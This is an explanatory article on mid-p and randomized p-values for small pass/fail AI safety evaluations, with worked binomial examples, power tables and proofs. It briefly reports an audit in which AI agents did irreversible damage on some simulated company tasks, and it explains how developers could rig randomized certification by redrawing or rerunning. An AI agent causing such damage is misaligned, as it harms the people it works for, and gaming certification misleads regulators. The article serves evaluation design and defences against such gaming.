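# Mid-p and Randomized P-values for Coarse Pass/Fail Safety Evaluations

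## How is a pass/fail score tested, and why does a coarse score miss the stated error rate?

Mid-p values and randomized p-values are adjustments to statistical tests on data that can take only a few different values. Statisticians developed them around 1950 for counts from small samples, and safety evaluations of AI models often yield such counts. An evaluator gives a model a set of items, such as requests it should refuse, marks each response as a pass or a failure, and adds up the failures. With 20 items there are only 21 possible totals. A score with so few possible values is called coarse, and a test on it usually cannot have the error rate its user states. With the usual exact test the actual rate is lower, sometimes by a factor of four or five, which makes the test much less able to detect a real effect.

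Small item sets are common because good items are expensive. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, point out that benchmarks for advanced or specialised abilities of large language models (LLMs) often have only tens to hundreds of items per task. Their examples include the AIME mathematics competition, with 15 problems, and a tool-use test with 20 questions. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, found almost no guidance on which tests to use below 100 items, and cites a survey in which only 16% of more than 400 benchmark papers reported any statistics.

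Audits of AI agents, models that act through software tools, can be just as small. Khurdi (2026), in *No Task Fails Every Time*, ran agents on 20 tasks in a simulated company system and counted the tasks on which an agent did irreversible damage. A small model did such damage on 7 of the 20 tasks, and the most capable model did on 1. Khurdi ran each task at least eight times, so these counts are not one-shot scores and only illustrate the scale of such audits.

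### Testing 1 failure in 20

Suppose an evaluator gives a model 20 items and it fails 1, an observed failure rate of 5%. The evaluator would like to claim that the model's true failure rate, meaning the share of all items of this kind that it would fail, is below 20%. A model with a true failure rate of 20% will occasionally do this well by chance, so the evaluator needs some protection against making the claim because of a lucky set of items.

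A hypothesis test starts from the opposite claim, called the null hypothesis, and tries to reject it. Here the null hypothesis is that the model fails on at least 20% of such items. If the observed score would be improbable enough under the null hypothesis, the evaluator rejects that hypothesis and certifies the model. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) sets up the certification of language models in the same way, with a failure-rate threshold that the user picks. A type I error is rejecting a true null hypothesis, which here means certifying an unsafe model. A type II error is failing to reject a false null hypothesis, which here means not certifying a safe model.

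How improbable is 1 failure? If the items are independent, so that failing one does not change the chance of failing another (a condition that real item sets often breach), the number of failures X among n items follows the binomial distribution:

P(X = k) = C(n, k) · pᵏ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

Here p is the true failure rate, and C(n, k) is the number of ways k of the n items can fail. At p = 0.2, the probability of observing no failures is 0.8²⁰, or 0.0115. Exactly one failure can occur in 20 ways, each with probability 0.2 × 0.8¹⁹, for a total probability of 0.0576.

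| Failures in 20 | Probability at a true rate of 20% | Probability of this many or fewer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0115 | 0.012 |
| 1 | 0.0576 | 0.069 |
| 2 | 0.1369 | 0.206 |
| 3 | 0.2054 | 0.411 |
| 4 | 0.2182 | 0.630 |

The p-value is the probability, under the null hypothesis, of a result at least as extreme as the one observed. Here, "extreme" means few failures, because a low failure count is evidence against the null hypothesis. The last column lists the p-values. For 1 failure, the p-value is the probability of 0 or 1 failures, which is 0.0115 + 0.0576, or 0.069. The null hypothesis covers every failure rate from 20% upwards. The calculation uses exactly 20% because, of these rates, it gives the highest probability of a low failure count. At a true rate of 30%, the probability of no failures is only 0.0008.

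Before the evaluation, the evaluator also fixes a level, the false-rejection rate that the test must not exceed. Here the level is 5%, so the evaluator rejects the null hypothesis if the p-value is 0.05 or less. One failure gives a p-value of 0.069, which is too high, but zero failures gives a p-value low enough to reject. No score has a p-value between these two, so the evaluator certifies a model only if it has zero failures. A model with a true failure rate of exactly 20% is certified by chance in 1.2% of evaluations. This worst-case rate is the size of the test, and it is well below the 5% level.

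Zhu and Chang (2026), in *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh*, applied nearly the same rule to an evaluation tool in a simulator. They took 20 components without any planted fault, counted how many the tool wrongly flagged, and required the exact one-sided 95% upper limit on the rate of wrong flags to be at most 0.20. The tool flagged none, so the limit was 0.139 and the result was labeled "SAFETY CONFIRMED". A single wrong flag would have pushed the limit above 0.20, because the limit is within the tolerance exactly when the test described above rejects. In practice, the rule allowed no wrong flags despite its stated tolerance of 20%.

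Power is the probability of rejecting the null hypothesis when it is false. Here it measures how often good models pass, whereas size measures how often models at the edge of the unsafe range do. A model with a true failure rate of 5%, a quarter of the threshold, has no failures with probability 0.95²⁰, or 36%, so it is not certified in 64% of evaluations. If the test also allowed 1 failure, the power would be 74%.

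Statisticians call this an exact test because it uses the true small-sample probabilities instead of an approximation, as Agresti and Gottard (2006) explain in *Reducing Conservatism of Exact Small-Sample Methods of Inference for Discrete Data*. The name is a little misleading, because the stated error rate is only an upper bound. In their illustration, the possible p-values are 0.02, 0.06, 0.12 and so on, so a user who sets the level at 0.05 is running a test of size 0.02. A test whose size is below its level is called conservative.

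The usual approximation also misses the stated error rate. It treats the observed failure rate as normally distributed, with a spread estimated from the data. For 1 failure in 20 it gives a p-value of about 0.001, so the model passes. Since 0 and 1 failures both pass, the real false-certification rate is 6.9%, above the stated 5%. Bowyer and colleagues show that error bars of this type are too narrow in small samples and shrink to zero width when a model gets every item right. They also describe the exact method as overly conservative.

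### The size jumps with the number of items

The gap between 5% and 1.2% arises partly from using 20 items. It depends on where the possible p-values fall, and adding one item changes them. The table keeps the threshold at 20% and the level at 5%.

| Items | Most failures that still certify | Size | Power at a true rate of 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | none possible | 0% | 0% |
| 14 | 0 | 4.4% | 49% |
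| 20 | 0 | 1.2% | 36% |
| 21 | 0 | 0.9% | 34% |
| 22 | 1 | 4.8% | 70% |
| 29 | 1 | 1.3% | 57% |
| 30 | 2 | 4.4% | 81% |

The test needs at least 14 items to reject the null hypothesis, and with 14 it rejects only if there are no failures. The same rule holds up to 21 items, but a result with no failures becomes less likely with each added item, so the size falls to 0.9% at 21. There, 1 failure has a p-value of 0.058, which is still too high to reject. At 22 items that p-value drops to 0.048, so the rule allows 1 failure and the size jumps to 4.8%.

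Adding items can reduce power. Extending the set from 14 items to 20 provides more evidence but lowers the chance of certifying the good model from 49% to 36%. Extending it again to 22 items nearly doubles the 36% chance.

The same sawtooth appears in much larger samples. The guide to the statistics package SAS gives the example of an airline that wants to show that fewer than 30% of its flights are late, when the true share is 20%. With 119 flights, the exact test has a size of 0.048 and a power of 0.804. With 122 flights, both are lower, at 0.033 and 0.762, because the highest passing count is still 27 late flights. With 123 flights, that count rises to 28 and the power recovers to 0.812. The peaks occur at the same sample sizes whatever the true share is, so a planner can choose one without knowing that share.

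Agresti and Gottard plotted the size of a 5% exact test for every sample size from 5 to 200, with a null hypothesis that the rate is at most one half. The size stayed below 5% throughout. They describe the conservatism as "quite marked" for small samples and note that it persists even in moderately large ones. Direct calculation for their null hypothesis gives a size of 1.1% with 10 items, 2.1% with 20, 4.4% with 100 and 3.8% with 200. Larger samples generally bring the size closer to 5%, but slowly and with reversals.

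### Why exact p-values run high

When the null hypothesis is true, the p-value for a measurement on a continuous scale is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. It therefore averages one half and is 0.05 or less exactly 5% of the time. Because of ties, an exact p-value from a coarse score averages more than one half.

Suppose we evaluate a model whose true failure rate is exactly 20% twice, each time on 20 fresh items. The p-value of the first evaluation is the probability that the second finds no more failures than the first did. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) defines the p-value this way, using an independent copy of the score. If the two scores could never be equal, each would be lower half the time by symmetry, and the p-value would average 1/2 over repetitions of the first evaluation. But coarse scores are often equal, and the exact p-value includes the full probability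 of a tie. If t is the probability of a tie, the average p-value is (1 − t)/2 + t, or 1/2 + t/2. In the running example, t is the sum of the squared probabilities of the possible scores, about 0.158, so the average p-value is 0.579.

The observed score's own probability also makes up most of the p-value in the single case. For 1 failure in 20, it contributes 0.0576 of the 0.069. The mid-p value includes half of this term, and the randomized p-value includes a random fraction of it.

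Not everyone regards the shortfall as a problem. Armitage and Berry, in *Mid-P Values and CI's based on them*, consider ten trials with a null rate of one half and a two-sided test, which counts both very low and very high scores as extreme. At the 5% level, this test rejects only for 0, 1, 9 or 10 successes, which occur in 2.2% of samples. They say this "causes no difficulty" as long as the analyst states the precise p-value, because results with a p-value of 0.022 or less do occur in exactly 2.2% of samples. Likewise, in the running example, p-values of 0.069 or less occur in exactly 6.9% of evaluations when the true rate is 20%.

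This is a fair point for a reader who takes 0.069 as graded evidence, but it is less useful to someone who has to grant or refuse a certificate, because that decision needs a cut-off. An evaluator could set the cut-off at 7% beforehand, and 1 failure would then pass. Moving it to 7% after seeing the 1 failure would void the guarantee. Some users also cannot accept an error rate that is only roughly right. Agresti and Min (2001), in *On Small-Sample Confidence Intervals for Parameters in Discrete Distributions*, observe that legal and regulatory applications in particular may require an interval to have at least its stated coverage whatever the true value is. A regulator who demands the same of a safety certificate has to accept some conservatism.

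### Who gains from the caution

Whether a conservative test is desirable in safety work depends on the null hypothesis, because a test that rejects too rarely favours that hypothesis.

If the null hypothesis is "unsafe", the test's caution means that more safe models fail it. The running example tests only whether the failure rate is below 20%, yet a model needs a true failure rate of about 0.26%, roughly one failure in 390 items, to have a 95% chance of passing all 20 items. A regulator who mainly fears certifying an unsafe model may find that acceptable. A developer whose model fails on 2% of items will not, because that model would be denied a certificate one time in three.

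In an evaluation for a dangerous capability, a model attempts 20 hazardous tasks, and the evaluator raises an alarm on good evidence that it can solve more than 20% of such tasks. Here the null hypothesis is "not dangerous", a solve rate of at most 20%, and high scores are the extreme ones. Suppose the model solves 7 tasks, or 35%. The probability of solving 7 or more at a true rate of 20% is 0.087, which is too high to raise the alarm. An alarm requires 8 solved tasks, which makes the size of the test 3.2%. The evaluation would miss a model with a true solve rate of 35% about 60% of the time, and the test's conservatism makes such misses more likely.

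The two tests use the same number of items, the same threshold and the same level. Together, they establish a rate below 20% if there are 0 unwanted results out of 20, a rate above 20% if there are 8 or more, and neither if there are 1 to 7. When the true rate is exactly 20%, about 96% of evaluations end in that middle range. The outcome there depends on the choice of null hypothesis, because the model stays uncertified under the first and raises no alarm under the second.

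The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has faced this choice with wastewater. Laboratories expose water fleas, fish and other organisms to a discharge and compare them with a control group. The traditional null hypothesis was that the discharge is not toxic. EPA's *National Pollutant Discharge Elimination System Test of Significant Toxicity Implementation Document* (2010) explains that when a test is imprecise, even a large difference from the control group may not reach significance, so a toxic sample can pass. A newer method, the Test of Significant Toxicity, uses the opposite null hypothesis, that the discharge is toxic. The significance level, which used to cap the rate of false alarms, now caps the rate at which toxic samples pass, as EPA (2024) explains in a training course. Dischargers with clean water also have a reason to produce more precise data, because precision now helps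 them pass.

A conference paper, *EPA's New Test for Significant Toxicity (TST)*, objected to the reversal, arguing that presuming every sample toxic until proven otherwise increases the risk of false permit violations. A false violation is the same kind of error as denying the good model its certificate, which happens 64% of the time. EPA had tried to limit this risk by setting targets for both errors. In what the agency calls chronic tests, which usually measure effects such as reduced growth or reproduction as well as deaths, the method should flag a sample with a 25% effect at least 75% of the time, and a sample with an effect of 10% or less no more than 5% of the time. To make these targets feasible, the agency let the significance level vary with the type of test, from 5% to 25%.

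An AI evaluator could borrow both the presumption of danger and the negotiable level, but pass/fail counts make them hard to apply. The incentive to supply more data is unreliable because going from 14 items to 20 can lower a good model's chance of being certified. The level can be negotiated only in large steps. With 20 items, allowing no failures gives a size of 1.2% and allowing 1 gives 6.9%, so no cut-off on the number of failures gives the stated 5%. Allowing 1 failure certifies a model with a 5% failure rate 74% of the time. Allowing 2 raises the size to 20.6% and that model's chance of being certified to 92%.

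## How does a randomized p-value reach the stated error rate exactly?

Allowing no failures in 20 gives a size below 5%, and allowing 1 gives a size above it. To get exactly 5%, an evaluator can certify every model with no failures and a random selection of those with 1 failure. Statisticians call this a randomized test. The boundary outcome is the score at which the decision is random, here 1 failure. The rejection probability, written φ, is the chance of rejecting the null hypothesis at a given score.

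The value of φ at the boundary outcome follows from what is left of the 5%. Zero failures has probability 0.0115 when the true failure rate is 20%, which leaves 0.0385. One failure has probability 0.0576, and only part of that fits:

φ = (0.05 − 0.0115) / 0.0576 ≈ 0.67

So the evaluator certifies a model with 1 failure about two times in three, and the size of the test is 0.0115 + 0.67 × 0.0576, or 5%. *Stat 5421 Lecture Notes* (Geyer, 2023) gives the formula for any threshold. With 20 items and a threshold of 30%, for example, the boundary outcome is 3 failures and φ is about 0.20.

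### Why the random choice belongs at the boundary

Other rules also respect the 5% level. For example, an evaluator could certify models with either no failures or exactly 8. At a true failure rate of 20%, the probability of exactly 8 failures is only 0.022, which keeps the size at 3.4%. But this rule would be absurd. A good model almost never fails 8 items, so certifying at 8 failures would barely raise its chance of being certified.

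The Neyman-Pearson lemma, from Neyman and Pearson's *On the Problem of the most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1933), excludes such rules. It identifies the most powerful test at a given level. That test ranks the possible outcomes by their likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the outcome under the alternative divided by its probability under the null hypothesis. Here the alternative is a good model with a true failure rate of 5%.

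| Failures in 20 | Probability at a true rate of 20% | Probability at a true rate of 5% | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0115 | 0.358 | 31.1 |
| 1 | 0.0576 | 0.377 | 6.5 |
| 2 | 0.1369 | 0.189 | 1.4 |
| 3 | 0.2054 | 0.060 | 0.3 |

Certifying at a given score adds the probability in the second column to the error rate, which can total at most 5%, and adds the amount in the third column to the power. The ratio is therefore the power gained per unit of error. Zero failures has by far the highest ratio. One failure has the next highest, and what remains of the 5% is enough to certify 67% of the time at that score.

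The proof that no other test does better takes a few lines. Write φ(x) for the probability that this test rejects at score x, and ψ(x) for the same probability under any rival test of size 5% or less. Write P₀(x) and P₁(x) for the probabilities of score x at true rates of 20% and 5%, and k for the likelihood ratio at the boundary outcome, about 6.5. For each score, consider the product

[φ(x) − ψ(x)] · [P₁(x) − k·P₀(x)]

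At 0 failures the second bracket is positive, and the first cannot be negative because φ(0) is 1. At 2 or more failures the second bracket is negative, and the first cannot be positive because φ(x) is 0. At 1 failure the second bracket is zero. Every product is therefore zero or positive, and so is their sum. That sum equals the difference in power between the two tests minus k times the difference in size. The rival's size is at most 5%, so the difference in size is zero or positive, and the difference in power must be too.

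The argument holds for any true failure rate below 20%, not just the good model's 5%. Each extra failure still lowers the likelihood ratio, so the ranking of the scores and the resulting test stay the same. Statisticians call such a test uniformly most powerful. As with the exact test, the size is the worst-case probability of certifying a bad model. At a true failure rate of 25%, the randomized test certifies only 1.7% of the time.

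### The randomized p-value and its uniform distribution

The randomized p-value expresses the same test as a number. The evaluator draws U, a random number equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and computes

p = P₀(X < x) + U · P₀(X = x)

where X is the number of failures in a hypothetical repeat and x is the number observed. For 1 failure in 20 this is 0.0115 + 0.0576U. A draw of 0.5 gives a p-value of 0.040 and a draw of 0.9 gives 0.063. The p-value is 0.05 or less exactly when U is at most 0.67, so rejecting at p ≤ 0.05 is the same as running the randomized test. For other scores the draw changes the p-value but not the verdict. With 0 failures the p-value is at most 0.0115, and with 2 it is at least 0.069. Setting U to 1 gives the ordinary exact p-value.

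When the true failure rate is exactly 20%, this p-value is uniform, meaning that it is at or below any level α with probability exactly α. The 21 possible scores can be represented as segments of a line of length 1, laid end to end in order of the number of failures. Each segment's length equals the probability of its score under the null hypothesis. The score determines the segment, and U determines a point chosen uniformly within it. Because each segment is chosen with probability equal to its length, the point is uniformly distributed over the whole line.

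Let F(k) be the probability of k or fewer failures under the null hypothesis. For any α below 1, exactly one score k satisfies F(k − 1) ≤ α < F(k).

- If the model has fewer than k failures, the p-value is at most F(k − 1), so it is never above α.
- If the model has more than k failures, the p-value is at least F(k), so it is always above α.
- If the model has exactly k failures, the p-value is at or below α when U ≤ (α − F(k − 1)) / P₀(X = k). Because U is uniform and independent of the score, this happens with a probability equal to the fraction on the right.

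Adding up the cases gives

P₀(p ≤ α) = F(k − 1) + P₀(X = k) · (α − F(k − 1)) / P₀(X = k) = α

At α = 0.05 the score k is 1, and the fraction is the φ of 0.67 found above.

In *Test statistics and p-values*, Gurevich and Vovk (2017) prove a more general form of the result and describe the random number as a tie-breaker. They order results by score first and by U only when scores are equal, so two results almost never tie. In the running example, the exact p-value averaged 0.579 because of ties. When U breaks them, the average is one half.

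### What the randomness buys

For a model with a true failure rate of 5%, the exact test has a power of 0.36. The randomized test also certifies the model 67% of the time when it has 1 failure, which adds 0.67 × 0.377 and brings the power to 0.61. The gain depends heavily on the number of items.

| Items | Boundary outcome | φ there | Power of the exact test | Power of the randomized test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
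| 13 | 0 failures | 0.91 | 0% | 47% |
| 14 | 1 failure | 0.04 | 49% | 50% |
| 20 | 1 failure | 0.67 | 36% | 61% |
| 21 | 1 failure | 0.84 | 34% | 66% |
| 22 | 2 failures | 0.02 | 70% | 70% |
| 29 | 2 failures | 0.95 | 57% | 81% |
| 30 | 3 failures | 0.07 | 81% | 82% |

Randomization removes the sawtooth in the exact test's power. An extra item can never reduce the power of a randomized test, because the evaluator could ignore that item and run the old test at the same size, and the best test on the larger set is at least as powerful.

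The table also shows a reason not to randomize. With 22 items the exact test has a power of 70%, more than the randomized test has with 20. An evaluator who can write two more items therefore gains more power by adding them than by randomizing, and doesn't have to defend a result that depends on a random draw. Randomizing is most useful when the number of items is fixed at a value where the exact test's error rate is well below the stated level, or when there are so few items that the exact test has little power. *Minimally Discrete and Minimally Randomized p-Values* (Habiger and Rudra, 2026) gives an example with few items, using five trials, a null success rate of 50%, an alternative of 80% and a level of 10%. The exact test rejects only for five successes and has a power of 33%. Also rejecting with probability 0.44 at four successes raises the power to 51%.

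### The method's rise and fall around 1950

Several statisticians arrived at the idea at about the same time. According to Gurevich and Vovk, Francis Anscombe used randomized p-values for special cases in 1948, and W. L. Stevens may have been the first to publish them in fairly general form, in *Biometrika* in 1950. In the same journal that year, K. D. Tocher extended the Neyman-Pearson theory to discrete data, and Egon Pearson, co-author of the 1933 paper, defended the approach. Pearson remarked that statisticians had known of the possibility for years.

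Sparks (1958) sets out Tocher's reasoning in *Tests of hypotheses and related problems in 2X2 tables*. An ordinary test gives each possible outcome a weight of 1 if it leads to rejection and 0 if it does not. Tocher treated this weight as a probability of rejection and allowed it to take any value between 0 and 1. He then showed that the most powerful test ranks outcomes by likelihood ratio and gives a weight of 1 to those above some point, a fraction to the next outcome and 0 to the rest. He applied this mainly to comparing two success rates. The analyst computes the tail probability with and without the observed outcome, rejects if the larger figure is within the level, accepts if the smaller one is above it, and draws a random number only if the level falls between them. Tocher considered this small change to the exact test better than the more elaborate alternatives then available. He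 noted that the draw makes a negligible difference for very large samples.

Stevens supposed that most people would find it "repugnant" to add a random element to a result already subject to sampling error, but argued that the procedure would "eliminate one uncertainty by introducing a new one", as Agresti and Gottard quote him. He was writing about confidence intervals, ranges of values meant to contain the true rate with a stated probability. With a coarse score, the actual probability depends on the unknown true rate, so the analyst has to widen the interval to keep that probability from falling below the stated one. Randomizing keeps the probability at the stated value, which allows a narrower interval.

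His argument is weaker for a test with a known threshold. In the running example, the evaluator can compute the exact test's worst-case false-certification rate, which is 1.2%, so there is little uncertainty to eliminate. The random number is useful there because it increases the test's power.

Pearson hoped that statisticians would come to accept randomization after an experiment, as they had gradually accepted it in the experiment itself. But assigning patients to treatments at random makes the data more trustworthy by preventing the sicker patients from ending up systematically in one group, whereas a random number drawn after scoring adds no information about the patients or the model.

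Pearson's hope was not fulfilled in routine data analysis. In *Exact inference for categorical data*, Agresti (2001) gives an example with eight observations where the exact test has a size of 0.014, and rejecting with probability 0.16 at the next most extreme outcome would raise it to 0.05. He dismisses this remedy because, in the real world, "data-unrelated randomization is unacceptable". Geyer writes that every statistician with a doctorate learns the theory in class and never uses it on real data. Randomized p-values are used in procedures that involve many p-values at once, such as multiple testing in bioinformatics, because, as Gurevich and Vovk explain, small departures from uniformity accumulate in these procedures and destroy their power.

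### Same data, opposite verdicts

Geyer's main objection is that two analysts can run the same test on the same data and reach different decisions. With 1 failure in 20, each rejects with probability 0.67, so two analysts who draw separately disagree 44% of the time. Habiger and Rudra describe a related problem, which is that an analyst who draws a new U has no chance of reproducing the earlier p-value exactly. (They also construct p-values that depend less on the draw.)

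In 1978, Joseph Berkson asked what scientist would choose between two drugs by tossing a coin. In his hypothetical trial, the new drug cured 30 of 35 patients and the old one 24 of 35, which gives an exact p-value of 0.077. Yates replied in *Tests of Significance for 2 x 2 Contingency Tables* (1984) that no scientist would expect to decide from one trial of that size, and that odds of 1 in 13 are far from negligible evidence. Like Armitage and Berry, he advised reporting the probability actually attained, but an evaluator who grants certificates would still have no rule for what to do after 1 failure.

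Such an evaluator objects partly on grounds of fairness. Suppose two developers submit models that each fail 1 item of 20, and only one gets a certificate. Nothing in their records explains the difference. Such cases would be common, because a model with a true failure rate of 5% has this boundary outcome in 38% of evaluations.

A defender of the random draw can point out that luck already decides much of the result. The same model passes without a draw 36% of the time and fails without one 26% of the time, depending on which items it gets. But the draw adds luck that an evaluator could avoid, while luck with the items comes from testing a sample and can't be removed without testing more items. Geyer prefers to keep the theory and report φ without drawing.

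### Drawing again until the model passes

In safety reporting, the person who draws U may have a stake in the result. Suppose a developer runs the evaluation in-house, sees 1 failure and draws U = 0.8, which means no certificate. Drawing again takes a fraction of a second and leaves no record. With one draw, this boundary outcome passes with probability 0.67. The probability rises to 0.89 if the developer can keep the best of two draws, and to 0.96 with three.

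In this example, a developer who cheats by redrawing U can raise the false-certification rate by less than two percentage points. Redrawing cannot help a model with 2 failures, because its p-value is at least 0.069 whatever U is. The rate therefore rises from 5% to only 6.3% with two draws, 6.7% with three, and 6.9% with unlimited redrawing, which is the size of a test that openly allows 1 failure.

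The ceiling is much higher for other item counts. With 14 items, φ is only 0.04 at 1 failure, so a single draw rarely passes the model. A developer who keeps redrawing will eventually pass it, which raises the false-certification rate from 5% to 19.8%. Reaching a better than even chance of passing takes 18 draws, which a computer can easily make.

When the null hypothesis is "not dangerous", redrawing instead lowers the test's power and keeps the error rate within 5%. In the capability evaluation described earlier, 8 solved tasks out of 20 raise the alarm, and a randomized test would also raise it with probability 0.33 at 7. A developer who wants to avoid the alarm redraws until it does not sound. This makes false alarms rarer, but it also removes the power that randomizing had added. For a model with a true solve rate of 35%, power falls from 46% back to the exact test's 40%.

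### A public random number

To keep the developer from redrawing U, the parties could agree before the evaluation starts that U will come from a named public source at a named time, such as the digits of a certain lottery draw. Everyone who analyses the score then uses the same U and reaches the same verdict, and anyone can check it.

Two parties who distrust each other can produce the random number together. Each seals a number between 0 and 1, and after the scoring they open both, add them and drop the whole-number part. If either number was drawn uniformly and independently of the other, the result is uniform too. It is not enough for the developer alone to publish the seed of a random number generator or seal a number in advance, because the developer could try many seeds and publish one that works, or choose a low number to seal.

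No one should learn U until the parties have registered the evaluation and fixed the marks. A developer who knows U beforehand could choose to submit a model only when U is below 0.67. One failure would then never prevent certification, and the false-certification rate among the evaluations that go ahead would be 6.9%. Similarly, if an ambiguous response would be the model's only failure, a grader who knows U also knows whether marking it as a failure would prevent certification, and could mark it accordingly.

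A public draw makes the verdict reproducible but no less arbitrary. A regulator could treat equal records equally within a round of evaluations by using one U for every model, so that models with 1 failure all pass or all fail. But a developer's model could still fail in one round and a rival's model with the same record pass in the next.

It also does not stop a developer from rerunning the evaluation on fresh items and reporting only the best run. This is a more serious weakness than redrawing because enough runs can push the chance of a false certificate toward 100%. If each run has a 5% chance of certifying a model at the threshold and the runs are independent, the chance of at least one false certificate is 14% after three runs and 40% after ten. The exact test is also vulnerable, but at 1.2% per run the chance is 4.5% after four runs, still under the stated 5%, and 11% after ten. The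 randomized test reaches 5% on the first run, so an evaluator who adopts it has more reason to require developers to register every run in advance and report them all.

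## What does the mid-p value correct, and what does it not guarantee?

The mid-p value replaces the random number U with its average, one half. It is the probability, under the null hypothesis, of results more extreme than the observed one, plus half the probability of the observed result:

mid-p = P₀(X < x) + ½ · P₀(X = x)

For 1 failure in 20, the mid-p value is 0.0115 + 0.0288, or 0.040. That is below 0.05, so an evaluator who uses the mid-p value certifies the model, and anyone who repeats the calculation reaches the same verdict. In the capability evaluation, where the model solved 7 of 20 hazardous tasks, the probability of a more extreme result (8 or more solved) is 0.032, and half the probability of exactly 7 adds 0.027. The mid-p value is 0.059, which is above 0.05, so there is still no alarm.

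The verdict changes in only one of the two cases because the mid-p value in effect rounds the rejection probability φ to 0 or 1. At the boundary outcome, the randomized test rejects when U is at most φ. The mid-p value sets U to one half, so the test rejects whenever φ is at least one half. It therefore rejects with 1 failure, where φ is 0.67, but not with 7 solved tasks, where φ is 0.33.

For a single count and a fixed threshold, the mid-p test is identical to the exact test when φ rounds down. When φ rounds up, the mid-p test also rejects at the boundary outcome, where the exact test cannot reject without exceeding its 5% level, so the mid-p test must have a size above 5%. In the running example, rounding up raises the size from 1.2% to 6.9% and the power for a model with a true failure rate of 5% from 36% to 74%. The table shows both cases for the 20% threshold.

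| Items | Size, exact test | Size, mid-p test | Power, exact test | Power, mid-p test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0% | 8.6% | 0% | 57% |
| 14 | 4.4% | 4.4% | 49% | 49% |
| 18 | 1.8% | 1.8% | 40% | 40% |
| 19 | 1.4% | 8.3% | 38% | 75% |
| 20 | 1.2% | 6.9% | 36% | 74% |
| 22 | 4.8% | 4.8% | 70% | 70% |
| 26 | 2.3% | 2.3% | 62% | 62% |
| 27 | 1.9% | 7.2% | 61% | 85% |
| 30 | 4.4% | 4.4% | 81% | 81% |

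The mid-p test's type I error rate still follows a sawtooth pattern, but it is sometimes above 5% and sometimes below, whereas the exact test's rate stays below 5%.

### Lancaster's reason for choosing one half

H. O. Lancaster proposed the mid-p value in 1949. According to Agresti and Gottard, he wanted a statistic for discrete data that analysts could easily combine across independent samples, as they already could with p-values from continuous data. He returned to the idea in a 1952 paper on counting experiments and in 1961, when he proposed it for testing whether two classifications of the same data are independent.

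Exact p-values combine badly because ties push their average above one half, and this upward bias accumulates when an analyst pools several of them. If t is the probability of a tie between two evaluations of the same model, and the p-value includes a fraction w of the observed score's probability, its average is (1 − t)/2 + w·t. This equals one half only when w is one half.

Halving also makes the two one-sided p-values add up to 1, as they would for a continuous measurement. An evaluator might test whether the failure rate is below 20% and, on the same data, whether it is above 20%. For 1 failure, the exact p-values are 0.069 and 0.988, which add up to 1.058 because both include the full probability of exactly 1 failure. The mid-p values are 0.040 and 0.960.

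The spread is nearly right too. A uniform p-value has a variance of 1/12. Once the score is known, the randomized p-value is uniform over a segment of length f, where f is the null probability of that score. The segment's midpoint is the mid-p value, and the variance within the segment is f²/12. The total variance is the variance of the midpoints plus the average variance within segments. Averaging f²/12 over the scores, each with probability f, gives Σf³/12, so

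Var(mid-p) = (1 − Σf³)/12

The statistician George Barnard used this formula in 1990 to standardise mid-p values before adding them. In the running example, Σf³ is 0.029, so the variance is 97% of that of a uniform distribution.

These results hold when the true failure rate is exactly 20%. The null hypothesis also includes higher rates, at which low failure counts are rarer and the mid-p value averages more than one half.

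### Less spread out than a uniform p-value

A correct mean and a nearly correct variance do not determine how often the mid-p value falls below 0.05. The strongest general statement about its distribution is that, when the null hypothesis is true, the mid-p value is below a uniform random number in the convex order, which ranks random quantities by how spread out they are. A function is convex if its graph curves upwards, like that of x², or is straight. One random quantity is below another in the convex order if, for every convex function h, the average of h is no larger for the first than for the second. The mid-p value therefore has the same mean as a uniform random number and is no more spread out around it.

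Hwang and Yang (2001), in *An Optimality Theory for Mid p-Values in 2 x 2 Contingency Tables*, established the result for tables that compare two groups. Rubin-Delanchy, Heard and Lawson (2015), in *Meta-analysis of mid-p-values*, recognised it as a case of the convex order, which let them apply known theorems to the pooling of mid-p values. Habiger and Rudra extended it to any p-value that is a straight-line function of U once the data are fixed. For the proof, let R be the randomized p-value, Q the mid-p value and h any convex function.

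1. For a given score, Q is the average of R over all values of U.
2. Jensen's inequality states that a convex function of an average is at most the average of the function. So for each score, h(Q) is at most the average of h(R) over U.
3. Averaging over the scores under the null hypothesis preserves the inequality, so E[h(Q)] ≤ E[h(R)].
4. R is uniform under the null hypothesis, so the right-hand side is the average of h for a uniform number.

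This ordering puts only a loose limit on the error rate. The function that equals 2α − q for q below 2α, and 0 otherwise, is convex and has an average of 2α² for a uniform number. By the convex order, its average for the mid-p value is therefore at most 2α². The function is at least α whenever the mid-p value is α or less, so the probability of such a mid-p value is at most 2α. A mid-p test at the 5% level therefore has a size of at most 10%.

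The same bound has a simpler proof for mid-p values. The mid-p value includes half the probability of the observed score and all the probability beyond it, so it is at least half the exact p-value. If the mid-p value is 0.05 or less, the exact p-value must be 0.10 or less, which happens at most 10% of the time under the null hypothesis.

A small evaluation can come close to this limit. Suppose it has 22 items and the failure-rate threshold is 10%. A model with a true failure rate of 10% has no failures with probability 0.098, so the mid-p value of that result is 0.049 and the evaluator certifies the model at the 5% level. The real false-certification rate is 9.8%, nearly twice the stated 5%.

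The bound suggests doubling the mid-p value to correct it. Wang (2020), in *Testing with p\*-values*, shows that this always produces a valid p-value, one that is at or below any level α with probability at most α under the null hypothesis. But for a single test, the doubled value is worse than the exact p-value because it equals the exact p-value plus the probability of more extreme results. For 1 failure in 20, it is 0.081 instead of 0.069.

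Wang also proves that a test keeps its false rejection rate within the chosen level if it compares the mid-p value with a random cut-off, drawn uniformly between 0 and twice that level. In the running example, this test has a size of 4.5% and a power of 56%. The ordinary randomized test has a power of 61%, so an evaluator willing to draw a random number would do better to use that test.

### The best estimate of the truth, under one penalty

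Hwang and Yang also justified the mid-p value, which many statisticians had considered ad hoc. They treated a p-value as an estimate of a quantity that is 1 if the null hypothesis is true and 0 if it is false, and penalised it by the square of its error. For one-sided tests, the optimal procedure they derived is the mid-p value.

The mid-p value has a smaller average squared error than the randomized p-value. Suppose a safe model has 1 failure in 20, so the quantity to estimate is 0. The mid-p value is 0.040, so its squared error is 0.040², or 0.0016. The randomized p-value has the same average, but the random draw adds a variance of 0.0576²/12, which raises its average squared error to 0.0019.

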